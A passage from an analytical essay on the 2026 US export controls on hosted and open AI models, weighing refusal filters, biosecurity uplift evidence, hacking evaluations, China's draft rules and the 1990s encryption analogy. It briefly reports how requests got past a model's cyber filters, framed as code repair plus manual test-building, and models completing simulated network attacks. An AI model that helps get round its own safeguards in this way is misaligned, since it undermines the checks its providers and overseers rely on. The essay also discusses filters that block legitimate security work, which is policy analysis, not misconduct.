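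Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to the same mismatch in the legal basis. Commerce relied on a provision about military-intelligence uses by people from particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

The essay also casts doubt on whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. Under the rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is an export. But regulators have usually taken that to mean handing over something such as source code, and have classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules don't treat showing a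 foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Export law suits products that leave the seller's control, as encryption software did in the 1990s and model weights do now. For hosted models, lawmakers could instead write a rule that names the dangerous uses and gives the provider time to check users who need the model for those purposes.

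### What defenders lose when a model refuses

Even a well-drafted rule has to deal with the overlap between attack and defence. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read the research that prompted the June order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the requests that got through were to repair faulty code, and that the rest was manual work to produce tests of the repairs. Defenders find, fix and test faulty code in this way every day. She concludes that nobody can remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at defence.

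Later events partly support this. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique almost completely, which is more than Moussouris expected, but it also blocked harmless requests, as predicted. Anthropic said in June that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and it cited these complaints as evidence of how strong the safeguards were.

The phrase "most of the benefit" in the second premise is accurate for most people, but not for everyone. A translator or an accountant may never run into a cyber filter, but a security researcher may run into one every hour and then depend on the verification tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI have set up. The premise also assumes that the provider runs those tiers well, which a government can't guarantee by passing a law.

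The premise mostly fails for open weights. A developer can choose when to publish a model and what to leave out of it, but everyone then gets the same model, as they would with a published cipher. According to Just Security, export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes the models useful.

### How large the harm might be

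The third premise compares a harm that already happens with one that mostly hasn't happened yet. Police can count the phones they failed to open and the investigations that stalled. For AI, the frightening cases are an engineered pandemic or an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, and anyone estimating their likelihood has to start from indirect evidence.

In biology, the best evidence is still the February 2026 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Of its 153 novices, about four finished the core tasks with chatbots and about five with only the internet. With numbers this small, a standard calculation gives a 95% range for the chatbots' effect that runs from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out an increase in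 the success rate that would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

Other evidence is mixed and weaker. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit from chatbots, and Reflection found that its 2026 model gave no material help, but neither trial involved laboratory work.

Small probabilities matter here because the possible harm is large. If publishing a model added one in a million to the yearly chance of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be ten deaths a year. If it added one in a thousand, the expected toll would be ten thousand. No trial with 153 people can distinguish these cases, and strict controls could easily be worthwhile in one but not the other.

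Hacking ability is better measured, and scores have risen quickly. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the open model most skilled at hacking in June 2026, completed an average of 11 steps. A month later, Kimi K3 averaged 17. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. By December, K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on newer practice networks.

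The best evidence for the third premise therefore comes from hacking, where a typical incident would do much less harm than a pandemic. In biology, a single incident could be far worse than anything encryption conceals, but there is little evidence of uplift. Cryptographers reasonably ask supporters of exceptional access to estimate the risk of a leaked key, and supporters of AI controls should likewise have to estimate the danger they want to prevent. For biology, they don't know it within a factor of a hundred or more. That uncertainty can still justify caution, especially about releasing weights, because a developer who publishes them too early can't reverse the decision.

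### Restricted skills that reappear abroad

The strongest challenge to the conclusion concerns *s*, the share of people who could do the same harm by other means. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) acknowledge that export controls could be justified for a model with strong hacking skills, but argue that the controls fail in practice. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, a Chinese open model. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

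Large models can't be trained overnight, so these developers were taking advantage of the order with models they already had. Those models also weren't equivalent to the leading US models. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, less than a third of the leading US models' average, so an attacker who lost access to Mythos 5 in June couldn't have replaced it by downloading GLM-5.2. For the skill ExploitBench measures, *s* was still fairly low.

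But Fable 5's filters already blocked ordinary users from most of that skill, so the order prevented very little harm while taking access away from a very large number of people. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and a small group of chosen users, so the order prevented much more harm for each person who lost access, though those users were mostly defenders whom Anthropic had already checked.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the American controls on AI chips. After three years of controls, Chinese models handle about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In late 2024, they handled less than 2% of all traffic there. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing companies to work more cheaply. That is possible, but nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers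 had been able to buy every chip they wanted. A share of traffic on one service also reflects price as much as ability.

*s* also changes with time. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests within about five months, so a restriction on Mythos 5 alone could have delayed attackers by about that long. The delay helps if defenders use it to repair their software. Once it ends, the restriction still burdens legitimate users as much as before but prevents almost nothing. A control on a hosted model should therefore loosen as similar skills become available elsewhere. A provider can loosen its own control quickly, but changing a law usually takes longer.

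The order also did some lasting damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreign governments and companies learned from it that depending on American AI is risky. They overstate it when they say a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. Their figure of up to 70% is for foreign-born technical staff, many of whom are citizens or lawful residents, whom the order didn't cover. Their wider point about trust seems right, and customers who switch to open models are also out of reach of any filter.

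### China's draft controls

Fewer dangerous skills would reappear abroad if other countries restricted them too. China moved toward such restrictions on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. The draft would ban exports of AI malware generators but only restrict exports of flaw-finding tools. Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, attributes the proposed ban to the risk that criminals or other non-state groups could obtain the malware technology and use it against critical infrastructure and government systems.

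*China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (Mercer, 2026) lists the draft's tests for which large models it would cover, including training that took 10²⁶ calculations or a size of at least 2 trillion parameters. The rules would apply to a company that moved such a model's technology abroad, but not to one that only let foreigners use the model through a website or an app. The American order in June, by contrast, treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export in itself.

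Leaving out hosted models fits the second premise, because the provider keeps the weights and can still refuse requests. But the draft is also lenient about open weights. The spokesperson said that companies that openly publish AI technology would get automatic licences, and that the rules wouldn't cover technology already in the public domain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, is above the size limit, yet a company publishing such a model might have to do little more than file a form.

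This is close to backwards as a safeguard against misuse, since publication is the one export that nobody can reverse. It makes more sense as industrial policy. A consultant whom Mercer quotes sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Much also depends on whether a general model that can write exploits counts as malware technology, which the spokesperson did not settle. If it does, the ban could reach the strongest open models. Otherwise, the ban covers specialised tools but not the general models that can do the same work. The period for public comments ended on 15 November.

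### Open weights as a defence

Moonshot justifies publishing K3.1 Pro by arguing that open weights make everyone's software safer. Maier calls the argument serious and openly made. Moonshot says open weights help people who check old programs. It also wants hacking skills to spread gradually, with open models staying a few months behind closed ones. Luta Security similarly argues in its post that defence in general improves when defenders find the same flaws as attackers and fix them faster.

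The June order supports Moonshot's argument better than the example Moonshot gave. A hospital in Brazil that relied on Fable 5 to check its software lost access to the model in one evening, through no fault of its own. A hospital that had downloaded an open model would have kept it. Nobody can take back open weights, which makes them dangerous but also protects users from a supplier or a foreign government that changes its mind. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers after the order to use open models so that they could "control their fate".

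Attackers get an open model on the same day as defenders, and they can keep it too. Who gains more depends partly on how quickly each side can act. If an attacker can build an exploit in a day and a hospital takes 30 days to install a repair, the hospital's computers are exposed for 29 days. A better model shortens the time it takes to write both the exploit and the repair, but it does much less to shorten the weeks the hospital spends testing the repair and finding a night when it can restart its machines. Open models could still help defenders more in the long run, by helping them fix old flaws before anyone exploits them, but the first months after a release probably favour attackers.

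American policy on open models was unsettled through the summer and autumn. Lawfare reports that after officials spoke of sanctions and other limits on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers must still reduce the risks. That position seems better, because a developer can test what an attacker could do with a model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, without taking anything away from the people who download it later.

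### The comparison with the 1990s

Several commentators saw the June order as a repeat of the 1990s, when the US classed strong encryption as a munition and activists wore T-shirts printed with encryption code. In the Luta Security post, Moussouris joked about printing a new shirt declaring the request "fix this code" a munition. Corgea, another security company, argues that such restrictions bind the people who obey them, while attackers get around them. Both companies' customers are among those who lose when models refuse security work. Corgea concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a hosted model has a point of control that published mathematics never had, which makes restrictions on it easier to enforce.

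Moussouris also cites a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on export controls, that added "intrusion software" to the controlled list. The wording was so broad that it covered people who report flaws and help victims of attacks. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating it and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. This suggests that governments can fix a badly written control on hacking tools, though slowly, whereas better wording wouldn't have made export-grade encryption safe.

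A mistaken control on a hosted model can still do real damage, but it also leaves much less behind in other people's software than a mistaken control on encryption. Weak ciphers stayed in browsers and websites for some fifteen years after the export rules changed. The June order lasted 18 days, and the same models then came back with one stricter filter, which Anthropic could later adjust.

The comparison with the 1990s is closer for open weights, which anyone can copy as they could copy Zimmermann's PGP. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, nearly 90 times as much as a home computer with 32 gigabytes has. Most people who want to run such a model have to rent powerful computers, and the rental company can ask who its customers are. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open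 models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, and rented computing may be one of them. It will be a weaker chokepoint once much smaller models can do what Kimi K3 does now.
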